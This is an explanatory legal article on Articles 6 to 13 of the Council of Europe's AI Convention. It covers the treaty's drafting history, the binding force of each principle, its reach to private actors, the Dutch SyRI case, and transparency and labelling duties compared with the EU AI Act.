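# The principles in Chapter III of the Council of Europe's AI Convention (Articles 6 to 13)

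## What Chapter III is and how far it binds states

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS No. 225, "the Convention") is a treaty under which states commit to keeping the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chapter III (Articles 6 to 13) sets out the principles that states must build into how they handle AI. Article 6 governs how the principles apply. Articles 7 to 13 cover human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and personal data, reliability, and safe innovation.

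The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although its members include all 27 EU countries. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The Council drafts treaties but cannot legislate for its members, so each state decides whether to ratify them.

Two other instruments cover many of the same subjects. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly throughout the EU to those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. Its rules vary with risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment or policing, requires disclosure for some others, and places few or no requirements on most systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles as a non-binding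 recommendation in May 2019 and has since revised them. They address everyone who develops or operates AI and include transparency, robustness and accountability.

The Convention is binding law like the AI Act, but it places duties on states and leaves them to deal with companies and public bodies. A state or the EU becomes a "Party" by ratifying it. A Party's duties cover "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which means everything anyone does with a system from planning and design to retirement.

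### Drafting and current status

The treaty goes back to a December 2021 paper in which a Council of Europe committee listed possible elements of a legal framework for AI. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, then instructed a successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to draft a binding instrument that would be "conducive to innovation" and include "general common principles", which is why Chapter III is written in general terms.

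Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations as observers, according to the Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Seven were from the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. The others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 observers represented civil society and industry. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

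The preamble to the Council of Europe's revised zero draft presented the treaty as a complement to existing human rights conventions, meant "to fill in any legal gaps". The next version, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), omitted that phrase. The committee's chair prepared this draft after the first reading and marked with an asterisk every provision that the committee had not yet discussed. These included all of Chapter III, so its wording was the chair's proposal rather than text that states had accepted. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, after the second reading, shows the states' disagreements in square brackets and alternative options. The next text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published on 20 March 2024, has no such brackets, and its Chapter III is almost the same as the current one. The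 Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The Convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In mid-October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed one ratification and 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU deposited the ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

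Some web pages describe the treaty as already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying states. But the Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

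France is missing because the EU's governments took the view that only the Union should become a Party. Their reasoning, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), was that the Convention overlaps with EU law so heavily that the Union alone has the power to conclude it. The decision makes one exception. If the Union fails to get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, the body in which Parties will follow up the treaty, the Commission should propose that member states join as well.

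For now, the three ratifications by member states have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, but at least one, Switzerland, is moving slowly. *Artificial intelligence*, by the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM), puts the public consultation on the country's implementing law in spring 2027. Even if all four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the Convention would not bind its first Parties until 1 April 2027.

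### What Article 6 requires

In the final text (Council of Europe, 2024), the single sentence of Article 6 provides that Chapter III contains general common principles that each Party "shall implement" in regard to AI systems. "Shall" makes this an obligation, so a government that only praised the principles in a speech would be in breach. The obligation falls on the state, however, and whether a person could invoke a principle in court against an authority or a company depends on that state's own law.

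The rest of the sentence loosens the duty. Parties are to implement the principles "in a manner appropriate to" their domestic legal systems and to the Convention's other obligations. One country may pass a statute where another relies on regulators and case-law. The reference to other obligations sets a limit to this freedom, since it ties the principles to Articles 4 and 5, on human rights and on democracy and the rule of law. The drafters added in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report that no mention of domestic law in the treaty excuses a Party from its duties under international law. (The Explanatory Report helps in reading the Convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

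Most of the principles require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to a certain end. The July 2023 draft mostly used "take", which suggests that a Party must do something new. "Maintain" allows a Party to comply through laws it already has, and the drafters regarded new and existing measures as equally sufficient. A country whose discrimination law already covers decisions made by software can rely on that law under Article 10 without passing a new one. The measures the drafters listed as acceptable include legislation, industry agreements, court rulings, and measures without legal force, such as guidance and circulars.

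The EU has made the fullest use of this so far. Its governments decided that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as its data protection and non-discrimination rules. The EU will not pass a separate statute. The Council of the European Union justified this by noting that the Convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent". Where a principle in Chapter III goes further than the AI Act, other EU law has to cover the difference. The sections below discuss the articles where this might matter.

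Article 1(2) also requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A spam filter, for example, does not need the same safeguards as a system that helps to decide asylum claims. The EU AI Act also ties obligations to risk, but there the EU's legislature has set the risk classes, and a supplier can look up which one its product belongs to. The Convention has no such classes and leaves each Party to make its own assessment, so two Parties may treat the same system differently and both comply.

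The drafters wrote that no provision of the Convention is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The Convention's purpose is to make existing rights and obligations effective where AI is involved, a more modest aim than the zero draft's, which was to fill gaps.

The July 2023 draft of the Convention would have bound states more tightly to Chapter III. The chapter's opening clause required Parties to "observe" the principles and allowed no "restrictions, derogations, or exceptions" beyond those that a Party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted for certain purposes, including national security, public health, important economic interests, the prosecution of crime and the rights of others. By December the limit on exceptions had been removed and the verb was "implement". The removal weakened the chapter less than it might seem, because the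 list of purposes was long and a state with wide exceptions in its domestic law could have kept them. But the limit would have stopped a Party from inventing new exceptions for AI. In the final Convention, the constraints come instead from the human rights treaties that already bind each Party and from Article 34, which forbids reservations except one for federal states.

### The scale of verbs

The principles do not all bind with the same force. The difference lies in the verbs.

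| Article | Subject | What each Party undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Dignity and autonomy | adopt or maintain measures "to respect" them |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" that adequate requirements are in place |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" them |
| 10(1) | Equality and non-discrimination | adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for them |
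| 10(2) | Overcoming inequalities | adopt or maintain measures "aimed at" this |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" protection |
| 12 | Reliability | take, "as appropriate", measures "to promote" it |
| 13 | Safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate", controlled test environments |

"Ensure" is the strongest of these terms. If a Party's laws leave nobody answerable when a public authority's AI system violates someone's rights, that Party has not ensured accountability, however hard it tried. "With a view to ensuring" sets a test based on the purpose of the measures rather than their result, so a Party can meet it with a serious programme that falls short of its aim. "Promote" is weaker still, particularly next to "as appropriate". "Is called upon to" is the language of recommendations, and it is hard to see how a state could breach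 Article 13, which uses this phrase.

Even the firm articles leave Parties some latitude. Articles 8, 9 and 11 require a Party to take measures to ensure a result. Nothing in Chapter III is as direct as Article 15, in the later chapter on remedies, under which Parties "shall ensure" that procedural safeguards are available to people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects.

### Public bodies, private companies and the security exceptions

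The reach of Chapter III depends on whether it applies to companies, which build most AI systems and operate many of them. The July 2023 draft did not distinguish between public and private actors. Five months later, the negotiators were considering three options.

Option A kept the single scope. Option B applied the Convention in full to public authorities and those acting for them, but for private entities each Party would only take "appropriate steps" towards realising it. Option C also had a single scope, but put the public-private distinction in the chapter on implementation. Parties would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for the public sector, but would only undertake steps to address risks "progressively" for the private sector. The Council of Europe's draft does not attribute the options to particular states.

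The compromise appeared in the March 2024 text and became Article 3(1). Subparagraph (a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors that act on their behalf, such as a company that runs a welfare system under contract with a ministry. Subparagraph (b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. A Party may do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which include the principles, to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

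Subparagraph (b) is close to Option B, with the declaration as a concession to those who wanted more. A Party cannot do nothing, but the drafters accepted that it may need no additional legislation and may rely on voluntary measures. A state that takes the second course can therefore leave Articles 7 to 13 out of its dealings with private companies altogether. The drafters expected such states' approaches to "develop over time", but did not require this or set a deadline.

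Three signatories have declared how they will cover private actors. Norway declared on the day of signature that it will apply Chapters II to VI to them. The EU declared the same when it ratified, for those who place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, and said it would do this through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The other 18 signatories in Overheid.nl's list, including the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had filed no declaration by October 2026. A state may wait until it ratifies to file one.

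Some activities fall outside the treaty whoever carries them out. The treaty completely excludes matters of national defence, in words taken from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, and Article 3(3) exempts some research and development. Under Article 3(2), Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, with the "understanding" that those activities comply with international law. Two of the options considered in December 2023 were narrower, covering only "essential" national security interests and applying only *if* the activities complied with international law. Human rights law still binds a state in a security operation, but it is less clear that a state that breaks it also loses the exemption and falls back under Chapter III, as it would have with "if".

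The drafters tried to keep the national security exception narrow. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when their purpose is not security.

### Are the principles too general to bind?

Chapter III is legally binding but may require very little of states. Article 7, for example, obliges each Party to have measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy", but it doesn't specify which measures, so a breach would be hard to prove. By contrast, the EU AI Act lists the documents a supplier must keep. The Convention also has no court of its own to interpret its terms. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference of the Parties can issue recommendations on interpretation. Because a Party can "adopt or maintain" measures, a state may be able to ratify the Convention, list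 its existing laws and change nothing.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the drafters "purposefully" wrote the principles at a high level of generality, as overarching requirements that states could apply flexibly while the technology and its uses changed quickly. That is a fair reason for not writing a technical code into a treaty, which is slow to amend, but it does not help anyone recognise a breach.

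The duties around Chapter III offer better support. Article 26 requires each Party to have an independent oversight mechanism with the powers and resources to check compliance. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years on how it applies the Convention, so a government needs at least something to report.

Switzerland shows both possibilities. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting on implementing the Convention, at which participants concentrated on voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. If every Party stopped there, the critics would be right. But the government is also drafting an act to carry the Convention into Swiss law. According to Switzerland's OFCOM, the planned act includes rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and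 risk assessment, several of which closely follow the headings of Chapter III. General principles can evidently prompt a state to start drafting legislation if it intends to take them seriously.

The principles may also matter in cases where nobody invokes the AI Convention directly. Under the general law of treaties, a court interpreting one treaty takes account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. If an algorithm cuts someone's benefits and that person complains of a violation of the right to private life, judges could look to Article 8 of the AI Convention, on transparency and oversight, when deciding how much explanation the state owed. A reluctant court could refuse by citing the drafters' assurance that Chapter III leaves existing human rights obligations untouched. But human rights courts routinely work out what an old right requires of a new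 technology, and doing so does not create a new right.

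## Dignity, autonomy, equality and privacy: Articles 7, 10 and 11

Human rights treaties protected dignity, equality and privacy long before the Convention. Articles 7, 10 and 11 restate that protection for activities within the lifecycle of AI systems. What they add depends largely on each Party's existing law.

### Article 7: human dignity and individual autonomy

Article 7 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The treaty defines neither term, but the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report explains both. Dignity is the inherent worth of every person, whatever their background or circumstances, and it concerns how others treat them. AI can violate it by dehumanising people or reducing them to "mere data points". The report also warns against presenting AI systems as human in ways that interfere with dignity.

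Autonomy is the capacity for self-determination, which includes making choices without coercion. It requires that people have control over how AI is used in their lives and how it affects them. The drafters thought autonomy especially relevant because AI systems can imitate and manipulate.

The drafters described autonomy as one aspect of dignity, but a practice can harm one with little or no effect on the other. A benefits office that ranks claimants by a score without looking at their circumstances fails to treat them as persons, even if it takes no choice away from them. A sales chatbot that wins a lonely customer's trust by posing as a friend mainly interferes with the customer's choices.

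An article in the revised zero draft of January 2023 linked dignity to people's ability to reach informed decisions free from manipulation, according to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft mentioned dignity and autonomy in the purpose clause, Article 1, but had no article on them in Chapter III. By December they had their own article, worded almost as it is now, and the purpose clause no longer mentioned them. This change strengthened their position, because an article in Chapter III imposes a duty of its own, while a purpose clause guides the reading of other provisions.

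The final text omits the language on manipulation. The July draft moved it to the article on democracy, where the December draft put it in square brackets. The final article on democracy refers only to people's ability "to freely form opinions".

The July draft also protected autonomy in a more practical way. It would have required states, where appropriate, to offer people the option of dealing with a human in addition to an AI system or instead of one. This option had been removed by December. A feasibility study published by a Council of Europe committee in 2020 had gone further. As Stoyanova recounts, it recommended that people should in principle be able to refuse decisions made or informed by AI where these could significantly affect their lives. The Explanatory Report does not mention a right to refuse.

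Article 7 seems to forbid nothing that human rights law permits. The European Convention on Human Rights already prohibits degrading treatment, and the European Court of Human Rights treats personal autonomy as part of private life. The warning about human-like AI is the newest element, since the older treaties have nothing comparable. But it applies only where the imitation "interferes with human dignity", a kind of harm that existing law might already cover.

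Article 7 could matter more as an aid to interpretation. Stoyanova argues that in some contexts it could support reading existing human rights obligations to include a right not to engage with an AI system. An asylum seeker interviewed by software would have a plausible case for such a right.

Unlike the Convention, the EU AI Act mentions dignity and autonomy only in its preamble, but its Article 5 bans specific practices that threaten them. These include manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, certain kinds of social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In 2026 the EU added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies that break these rules face heavy fines.

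The Convention does not ban any use of AI. Article 16(4) only requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The first draft, in 2022, prohibited some uses, including social scoring used to decide access to essential services where vulnerable people were at risk of harm.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records some governments' reactions. Japan called the article on prohibitions too ambitious and doubted it was feasible. Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring, but thought such rules didn't belong in an instrument about a technology. Sweden asked why the draft singled out these systems. The July 2023 draft still required states to set up mechanisms for a ban or moratorium, but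 the final text only requires them to assess whether one is needed.

The OECD's counterpart is its principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy". It lists dignity and individual autonomy among the values that AI actors should respect.

### Article 10: discrimination and existing inequalities

Article 10 contains two duties. Paragraph 1 requires Parties to have measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination. Paragraph 2 concerns existing inequalities, whether or not anyone is now breaking the law. For example, paragraph 1 applies if a recruitment tool rejects women because of their sex. Paragraph 2 may also apply if the tool rejects them because past barriers kept them out of the jobs it treats as relevant experience.

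Article 10(1) protects equality "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", a qualification that was not in the July 2023 draft. The drafters confirmed that they meant the existing human rights law that applies to each Party, so the level of protection can differ between Parties. For example, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in connection with other rights in that treaty. Protocol No. 12 contains a general prohibition, but many Council of Europe members have not ratified it.

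What is now Article 17, which requires Parties to implement the Convention itself without discrimination, also lost its list of prohibited grounds. In the July draft, the list included sexual orientation, gender identity, disability and combinations of grounds. The chair had not marked this article as undiscussed, so it was among the few that the committee had provisionally accepted. By December the words "on any ground", tied to international law, had replaced the list. The new wording is just as broad on its face, but a state that does not recognise gender identity as a protected ground can now more easily argue that the Convention does not require it to.

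Paragraph 2 developed differently, as the Council of Europe's drafts and final text show:

| Text | Duty | Aim | Intended outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | "is called upon to adopt special measures or policies" | "eliminating inequalities" | "fair, just and equal" |
| December 2023 draft | "undertakes to adopt measures" | "overcoming inequalities" | "fair, just and equitable" |
| Final text | "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures" | "overcoming inequalities" | "fair, just and equitable" |

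The duty changed from a recommendation to an obligation, but its aim was weakened. "Eliminating" inequalities describes an end point, while "overcoming" them can describe a long effort. "Equitable" outcomes also leave more room for differences than "equal" ones. Stoyanova writes that the December draft left the July wording unchanged, but most of the change had already happened by then.

The last changes came in the March 2024 text, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which added the words "or maintain" and the phrase "in relation to activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. Without the lifecycle phrase, the paragraph read literally as a promise to tackle inequality in general.

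The change from "special measures" to "measures" may be as important as the change of verb. In the UN conventions on racial discrimination and discrimination against women, "special measures" refers to positive action, such as quotas or targeted recruitment. Some legal systems tightly restrict positive action. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The broader word would therefore have suited the United States, although no public document shows that the United States asked for it.

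The French version is as authoritative as the English, but its paragraph 2 differs. In the Council of Europe's final text, the French refers to measures to "supprimer" (eliminate or abolish) inequalities *in* AI activities, whereas the English has measures "in relation to" those activities. The French aim is thus stronger, but its scope is narrower. The Explanatory Report supports the broader English reading, since it refers to "structural and historical inequalities" and states that the views of affected people should inform the measures where appropriate. It also leaves each Party to comply in line with its own human rights obligations.

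### Where bias comes from

A Party that wants to prevent discrimination by AI has to know where to look for it. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report names the following sources:

- Developers may build their own conscious or unconscious stereotypes into a system.
- The underlying model may already be biased when a developer builds a new system on top of it.
- Training data may be inaccurate or unrepresentative.
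- Developers may combine groups inappropriately when they process data, or test a system against data that do not reflect the people it will serve.
- Bias may enter after release, through a biased environment, misuse, deliberate attacks or faulty self-learning.
- Users may trust a machine's output too much (automation bias) or accept it because it supports what they already think (confirmation bias).

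The drafters added two broader categories. "Technical bias" comes from how developers apply machine learning and is not in the data. "Social bias" is a failure to account for past or present inequality when people design and train a system. Türkiye had given an example in its comments on the first draft. If developers train a crime-reporting system mostly on data from areas where minorities live, its reports will seem to show that minorities commit the most crime. Every record in the dataset might be accurate, so checking for errors would not reveal the problem.

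The EU AI Act turns part of this list into specific requirements. Suppliers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. However, a supplier may need data on people's ethnicity to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, and EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such data. The original Act made a narrow exception for suppliers of high-risk systems, subject to safeguards, and the 2026 amendments extended it to other cases. The Convention does not address this conflict between equality and privacy.

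The AI Act has no real equivalent of Article 10(2), so the EU has to rely on its other laws. The European Commission's proposal to conclude the Convention, in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), describes the equality principle as "fully consistent" with EU non-discrimination legislation, but legislation can be consistent with the principle without fully covering it. The EU's equality directives prohibit discrimination and mostly allow, rather than require, member states to take positive action. The founding treaties commit the Union to eliminating inequalities between men and women. The EU may find it harder to show which measures fulfil Article 10(2) for ethnicity or disability.

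Of the OECD AI Principles, the one on inclusive growth is closest to Article 10(2). It encourages stakeholders to use AI to reduce economic, social, gender and other inequalities. Under Article 10(2), states legally undertake to pursue a similar aim, though with wide discretion.

### Article 11: privacy and personal data

Privacy and data protection overlap but differ. The Explanatory Report describes privacy as a group of interests: limiting others' access to one's life, keeping some matters secret, controlling information about oneself, and protecting one's identity and one's physical and psychological integrity. Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people, even if it is not secret. A public list of company directors may reveal nothing private, but someone who feeds it into an AI system is still processing personal data. Conversely, a camera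 that watches a home can invade privacy even if nobody records the images.

Article 11(a) requires measures to ensure that both "privacy rights of individuals and their personal data" are protected. Under Article 11(b), the measures must also ensure that individuals have "effective guarantees and safeguards". The drafts show a mixture of gains and losses:

- In July 2023, paragraph (a) protected only "the privacy of individuals", with data protection laws as a means to that end. The final text protects personal data as well as privacy.
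- The July draft referred to "personal data protection and data governance laws and standards". The final text refers to "laws, standards and frameworks" without naming a type, and "frameworks" can include voluntary ones.
- "Data subjects", the term in European law for the people whose data someone processes, became "individuals".
- Safeguards had to be "appropriate" in July and "effective" from December onwards.
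- The December draft required safeguards only "if required under" other legal obligations. The final text requires them "in accordance with" those obligations.

Removing "data governance" narrowed the article's focus to people, because the term can cover rules on the quality, sharing and storage of any data, personal or not. Replacing "data subjects" with "individuals" may have helped some people. A system can harm a person by applying a pattern learned from others' data, and "individuals" covers that person more naturally. Removing "if required", the last change in the list, also strengthened the article, because a state without data protection law could have used those words to argue that it owed no safeguards.

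The article still does not require any one model of data protection. The drafters wrote that it does not "endorse or require any particular regulatory measures" in any jurisdiction. They named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Council of Europe's own data protection treaty, Convention 108+, only as examples. The preamble mentions data protection rights "as applicable", which avoids implying that every Party has joined the Council's 1981 data protection convention.

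There is no public record of which states needed this flexibility. Stoyanova found that the plenary papers contain nothing about states' positions and that the drafting group met confidentially. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the treaty for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, was admitted to the plenary but not to the drafting group. She noted in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) that only potential Parties could attend the group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had asked to exclude civil society so that countries' positions would not become public.

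The United States is the most likely beneficiary. It had no general federal data protection act during the negotiations, had not joined the 1981 convention, and does not generally use the term "data subject" in its law. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* lists it with Canada and Japan among the states that negotiators wanted to keep on board, but does so when discussing the dispute over private companies. This evidence makes an American role in Article 11 plausible but does not prove it. Stoyanova's conclusion that the article's two obligations were uncontested is doubtful, since the whole article was in square brackets in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft.

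EU law is far more specific than Article 11. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing, limits the purposes for which an organisation may use data, and gives people enforceable rights. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone, although it has many exceptions. The AI Act leaves these rules in place and adds a few more, such as a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The OECD principle, like Article 11, names privacy and data protection without prescribing a regulatory model.

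In her report, Ævarsdóttir regretted that the Convention had not framed privacy and equality as individual rights. Framing them that way would have given people something more definite to invoke, but it would have conflicted with the drafters' decision not to create new rights.

### A test case: the Dutch SyRI system

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a chosen area. A separate agency linked their files under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. The law allowed the system to use 17 categories of data, including employment, housing, education, debts and benefits. If the model flagged someone, officials restored the person's identity, reviewed the case and could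 issue a risk report, which might lead to an investigation. The government did not routinely tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report on them. It also kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it.

Civil society groups, two writers and a trade union challenged the system. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life. The court accepted that combating fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life, because it was too opaque and too difficult to check. The government did not appeal.

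If the AI Convention had been in force, the claimants would first have had to show that it applied to SyRI. Its definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which the Explanatory Report contrasts with simpler software that follows rules written solely by humans. The Dutch government denied that SyRI used self-learning methods, and the court could not verify this because the government had not disclosed the model. Whether SyRI used such methods made no difference under the European Convention on Human Rights, which offers more protection on this point because its right to private life applies to intrusive software of any kind.

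If SyRI did count as AI, Article 7 would have fitted the claimants' complaint that the state had treated whole neighbourhoods as collections of data points and that residents had no control over the consequences. But the article would probably not have changed the outcome, because the court could already apply a right to private life that includes personal autonomy, along with an established test for deciding when an interference is justified.

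Article 10 would have added more to the SyRI case. The government had used the system only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that it would make connections based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or a migration background, but they could not tell whether it did without seeing the model. They decided the case on privacy and made no finding of discrimination. Article 10(1) would have shifted attention to what the state had done beforehand. If the government had never tested the model for bias, it would have struggled to identify measures it had taken "with a view to ensuring" equality. Article 10(2) would also have raised the question of whether concentrating fraud checks in poor districts made existing inequalities worse.

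Article 11 would have added the least in the Netherlands. The court interpreted the right to private life in the light of data protection principles in the GDPR, including transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should process no more data than it needs. Article 11 refers back to the same kind of law. It could do more in a country that has neither the GDPR nor the European Convention on Human Rights, because claimants there could at least demand to know what "effective" safeguards the state had put in place. (The explanations that authorities owe to affected people come mainly under Article 8 of the AI Convention.)

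A Dutch authority introducing a similar system today would also have to consider the EU AI Act. The Act classes many AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk, although the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for such systems to December 2027. The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from unrelated characteristics, such as a spouse's nationality or whether a household has an internet connection. Depending on which data and indicators it used, a new SyRI could be illegal from the start, and a court would not need to weigh the residents' privacy against the aim of fighting fraud.

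## Transparency, oversight and accountability: Articles 8 and 9

Under Article 8 of the Convention, each Party must have laws or other measures that place activities within the lifecycle of AI systems under "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to their context and risks. This addresses the problem in the SyRI case, which the Dutch government lost largely because neither the residents nor the judges could find out how the model worked. Article 9 requires measures to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for the harm that those activities cause. The drafters called the two principles inseparable because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a system that outsiders cannot examine.

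### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes transparency as openness and clarity in how people govern AI. "Appropriate artificial intelligence actors", such as developers and operators, should be able to understand how a system works and reaches decisions. Other people with a stake in the system should also be able to understand this "where necessary and appropriate". The report lists measures such as recording where training data came from, how developers tested the system and which risks they tried to reduce. Transparency should also include telling the people concerned how far a consequential decision is automated.

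The drafters highlighted two aspects of transparency. Explainability is the capacity to give sufficiently understandable reasons why a system produced an output. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system arrives at its outputs, which involves making its internal logic accessible to experts and non-experts.

Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application. "Your income is low and you missed two payments" is an explanation of the decision. The system is interpretable if someone can follow how it turns income, payment history and forty other inputs into a score. The bank might be able to explain the decision even if the system isn't interpretable, for instance by testing which changes to the application would have altered the result. But that explanation is an inference about the system and may be wrong.

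Neither term appears in the Convention itself. Both 2023 drafts included "explainability" in one bracketed option for the preamble, but the negotiators did not adopt it. Stoyanova notes that the 2020 feasibility study had recommended giving people an explanation of decisions that affect them, and making systems at least auditable where no explanation is possible. The European Commission's memorandum, reproduced by EU Monitor, lists explainability among the elements that the Convention and the AI Act share, though this is true of the Convention only if one counts the commentary.

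The OECD AI Principles are more explicit. Under their principle on "transparency and explainability", AI actors should provide, where feasible and useful, plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, and should enable people harmed by the output to challenge it.

The Explanatory Report describes explanations as particularly important in healthcare, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice, and suggests that transparency there could take the form of a list of the factors that a system considers. This is a modest standard, because the list may be identical for every applicant, in which case none of them can learn from it which factor counted against them.

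Transparency can also conflict with privacy, trade secrets, national security, public order or the independence of judges. The drafters wrote that Parties must strike "a proper balance" between these interests, so a company's claim to secrecy does not automatically prevail. For example, a regulator might inspect a model in confidence while the public receives a summary. The drafters also recognised that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular outcome, and wrote that transparency in such cases is "a question of degree".

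Article 8 leaves open whether a state may use a system that nobody can explain, provided it explains as much as it can, or must choose a different one. The commentary supports the first reading, since it makes explainability subject to technical feasibility. But the article requires "adequate" transparency and makes no exception for technical difficulty, which supports the second. It would be odd if a state could reduce its duty by using an inexplicable system to decide asylum claims when it could have chosen a simpler one. The French text gives the second reading less support, because it requires transparency suited to the context and risks but has no equivalent of "adequate".

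Stoyanova concludes that Article 8 was not contentious, as she found no change between drafts except for a clause on AI-generated content. However, the "adequate oversight mechanisms" required by the July 2023 draft had also become oversight "requirements" by December. Unlike a mechanism, a requirement can exist only on paper. Her conclusion still seems right, because this part of the article had no square brackets in December.

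### Labelling AI-generated content

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) did not mention AI-generated content in its transparency article. The December draft added a second paragraph, entirely in brackets, under which Parties would adopt or maintain measures "to enable detection and transparency" of such content. It began "In view of Article 5", referring to the article on democracy. In the final text, the paragraph is reduced to a clause at the end of Article 8, which states that the transparency and oversight requirements include "the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems".

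The new wording is broader because it drops the link to democracy, so it covers a cloned voice in a telephone fraud as well as a fake video of a candidate. It is probably also weaker. "Detection" suggested tools that could find AI-generated content even if its maker had not labelled it, while a Party can more easily meet a duty of "identification" through labels alone. The drafters gave labelling and watermarking (embedding a recognisable signature in a system's output) as examples, and made both subject to the availability and proven effectiveness of the technology. This caution is sensible because people who want to deceive can use tools that add no watermark.

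Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of real people, places or events, must disclose that the content is artificial. Professional users must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

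These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave suppliers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems already on the market into line with the marking rule. The Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking, according to the law firm COBALT (2026).

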